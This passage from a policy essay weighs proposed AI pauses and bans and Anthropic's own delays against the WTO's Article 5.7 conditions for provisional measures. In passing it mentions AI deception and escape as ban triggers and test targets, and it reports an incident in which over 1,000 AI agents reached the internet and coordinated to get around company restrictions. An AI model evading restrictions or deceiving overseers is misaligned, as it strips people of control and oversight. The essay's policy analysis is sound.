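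The boundary between the pause and the ban may matter more than how either one ends. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include a system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most definitions set a much higher bar, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet this one. The bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, including deceiving people and helping to design weapons.

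A system that crossed this line would move from a restriction that provides for its own end to one that does not. As AI improved, more systems would cross the line, leaving fewer for the department to approve under its new procedure. The 2025 statement, which Sanders's own March bill quotes approvingly, would let scientists and the public lift the prohibition on superintelligence one day. The September bill contains no such provision, although a later Congress could repeal it.

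### A research programme with very little restriction

The AI Risk Evaluation Act is nearly the reverse of the other two bills. No company could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, though the model would not have to pass the tests. The department would collect data on how likely AI is to escape control, help an enemy build weapons, attack critical infrastructure or secretly pursue aims of its own.

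The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan could go as far as nationalising AI development if superintelligence seemed likely. This is the clearest link between evidence and a later decision in the three bills. A version of it may survive the end of this Congress, because a broader draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a duty to participate and an evaluation programme.

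The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This would mainly end the research, whereas the usual worry about sunset clauses is that they end a restriction too early. The compute threshold could also become outdated within those seven years. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, then by the end, matching a model that was at the threshold on the first day would take only about 1/2,187 as much, or roughly 4.6 × 10²² operations. Developers could then build such models without having to submit them. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered models, but Congress would have to approve it, so the threshold is likely to lag behind these efficiency gains.

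### Amodei's law and Anthropic's own delays

In the September essay, Amodei recalled thinking that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk.

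The November essay describes two ways to gain that time by law, according to CyberScoop. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research or block new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. A federal standards centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This gives the restriction a lifting criterion that evidence can meet, but "corresponding" is hard to define. If a new model is twice as good at hacking, somebody has to decide how much better its safeguards must be, and the proposal leaves most of that decision to the regulator.

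Amodei also proposes a waiting period. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that after training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that time it can still use the new model for safety and security work. This is sensible because for two weeks only the people trying to make AI safer can use the best research tool.

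But the wait ends on a fixed day, whatever that work has found. It would also gain less time than Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A straight line through those two results suggests that a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and that gaining a full year would require waiting about six months after each new AI model. These figures depend on one group's model of AI progress, but the reason the delays are short would apply in most others.

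Anthropic has also put off training its next generation of models from November to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, no security incident caused the delay, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Separately, Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect people trying to use a model for harm.

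The release pause is the closest of these to a provisional measure. Anthropic identified a specific gap, assigned people to work on it, and will lift the restriction when the filters are good enough. The training delay has a review date but a vaguer criterion, since satisfaction with "progress" could mean almost anything. In both cases Anthropic judges its own work, and because it went public in November, it also has shareholders who would like the restrictions lifted.

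Some AI companies have promised to stop if they lose the ability to operate their technology safely. Sen. Sanders's office cites three of these pledges in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release. Anthropic softened its promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under each pledge, work can resume once the company has adequate safeguards, and the company decides what is adequate. Rep. Casar objects that no other industry operates according to its own tolerance for risk.

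Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His essay doesn't specify a result that would convince the company of this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful developers can make AI turn out well. A decision to continue should have a stopping criterion, just as a restriction should have a lifting criterion.

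### How the proposals measure up to Article 5.7

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement does not bind any of these proposals, but its four conditions are a good standard for assessing them. The grades are rough judgements of each proposal as a restriction, not of its overall merit.

| Proposal | Evidence is insufficient | Uses available information | Seeks the missing evidence | Reviews in reasonable time |
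|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| MIRI treaty draft | Met | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Plan A | Met | Met | Met | Unclear |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Met | Met | Met | Partly |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause) | Met | Met | Partly | Not met |
| Amodei's proposed law | Met | Met | Met | Partly |
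| Anthropic's delays | Met | Met | Met | Partly |
| Company halt pledges | Met | Partly | Partly | Not met |

Nearly all of the proposals meet the condition on insufficient evidence. Informed people's estimates of the risk from superintelligence run from very small to more than 90 percent, which suggests that nobody can yet carry out an adequate risk assessment. The data centre bill is an exception for some of its purposes, because engineers and economists can already measure how data centres affect water supplies and electricity bills. If those effects are bad, an ordinary permanent rule would be the right response, since no further research is needed first.

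The bills also differ in the evidence behind them. The findings in the data centre bill are mostly quotations from famous people. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity would have some value as evidence under WTO case law, which lets a government rely on qualified and respected scientists even if they are in the minority. Jeff Bezos's reported plans to automate Amazon's warehouses are not evidence of a danger to human survival. By September the sponsors had much better evidence. Sen. Sanders's office cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

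Most of the proposals fall short on research and review, and the strictest tend to do worst. This is probably because people who are sure that superintelligence would be a disaster see little point in funding research into whether it would be, and those who want more research are often reluctant to stop anything while they wait for the results. A legislature could combine the Energy Department's testing programme with the September bill's pause without contradicting the purpose of either.

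### Whether a law or public consent can count as evidence

The data centre moratorium ends when Congress passes certain laws, and the prohibition in the 2025 statement can be lifted only with the consent of the public as well as of scientists. Judged strictly by Article 5.7, neither criterion is evidence-based, because neither is a finding about AI. Both restrictions would remain in place even if a study proved that the next generation of AI was harmless.

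The sponsors of the data centre bill would probably answer that the main thing missing is safeguards rather than research. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that they presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for strong federal safeguards, and that Sanders feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for what was coming. A technology's danger depends partly on the rules around it. Flying, for example, is safer with air traffic control, and it would not be unscientific to keep planes on the ground until the control towers were working.

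Requiring a regulator, or a law that creates one, supports the research duty, because evidence of safety is of little use until someone independent can check it. This reasoning fits the September bill's pause and the first of the eight requirements in the March bill, but not the conditions on union jobs or sharing the industry's wealth. Those may be excellent policies, and using a moratorium as leverage to get them is normal politics, but no discovery about AI would make them more or less necessary to its safety.

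Public consent is harder to judge. How much risk to accept is a political choice, and signatories of the 2025 statement could reasonably say that the purpose of public buy-in is to make that choice.

The timing of public consent makes a large difference. If voters or their representatives set the acceptable risk beforehand, the restriction stays provisional because research can still end it. If the government asks the public only after the results are in, with no standard to apply, the public can veto lifting the restriction even when the research supports it. This happened with the Swiss moratorium on GM crops once the government made new rules depend on consumers' acceptance.
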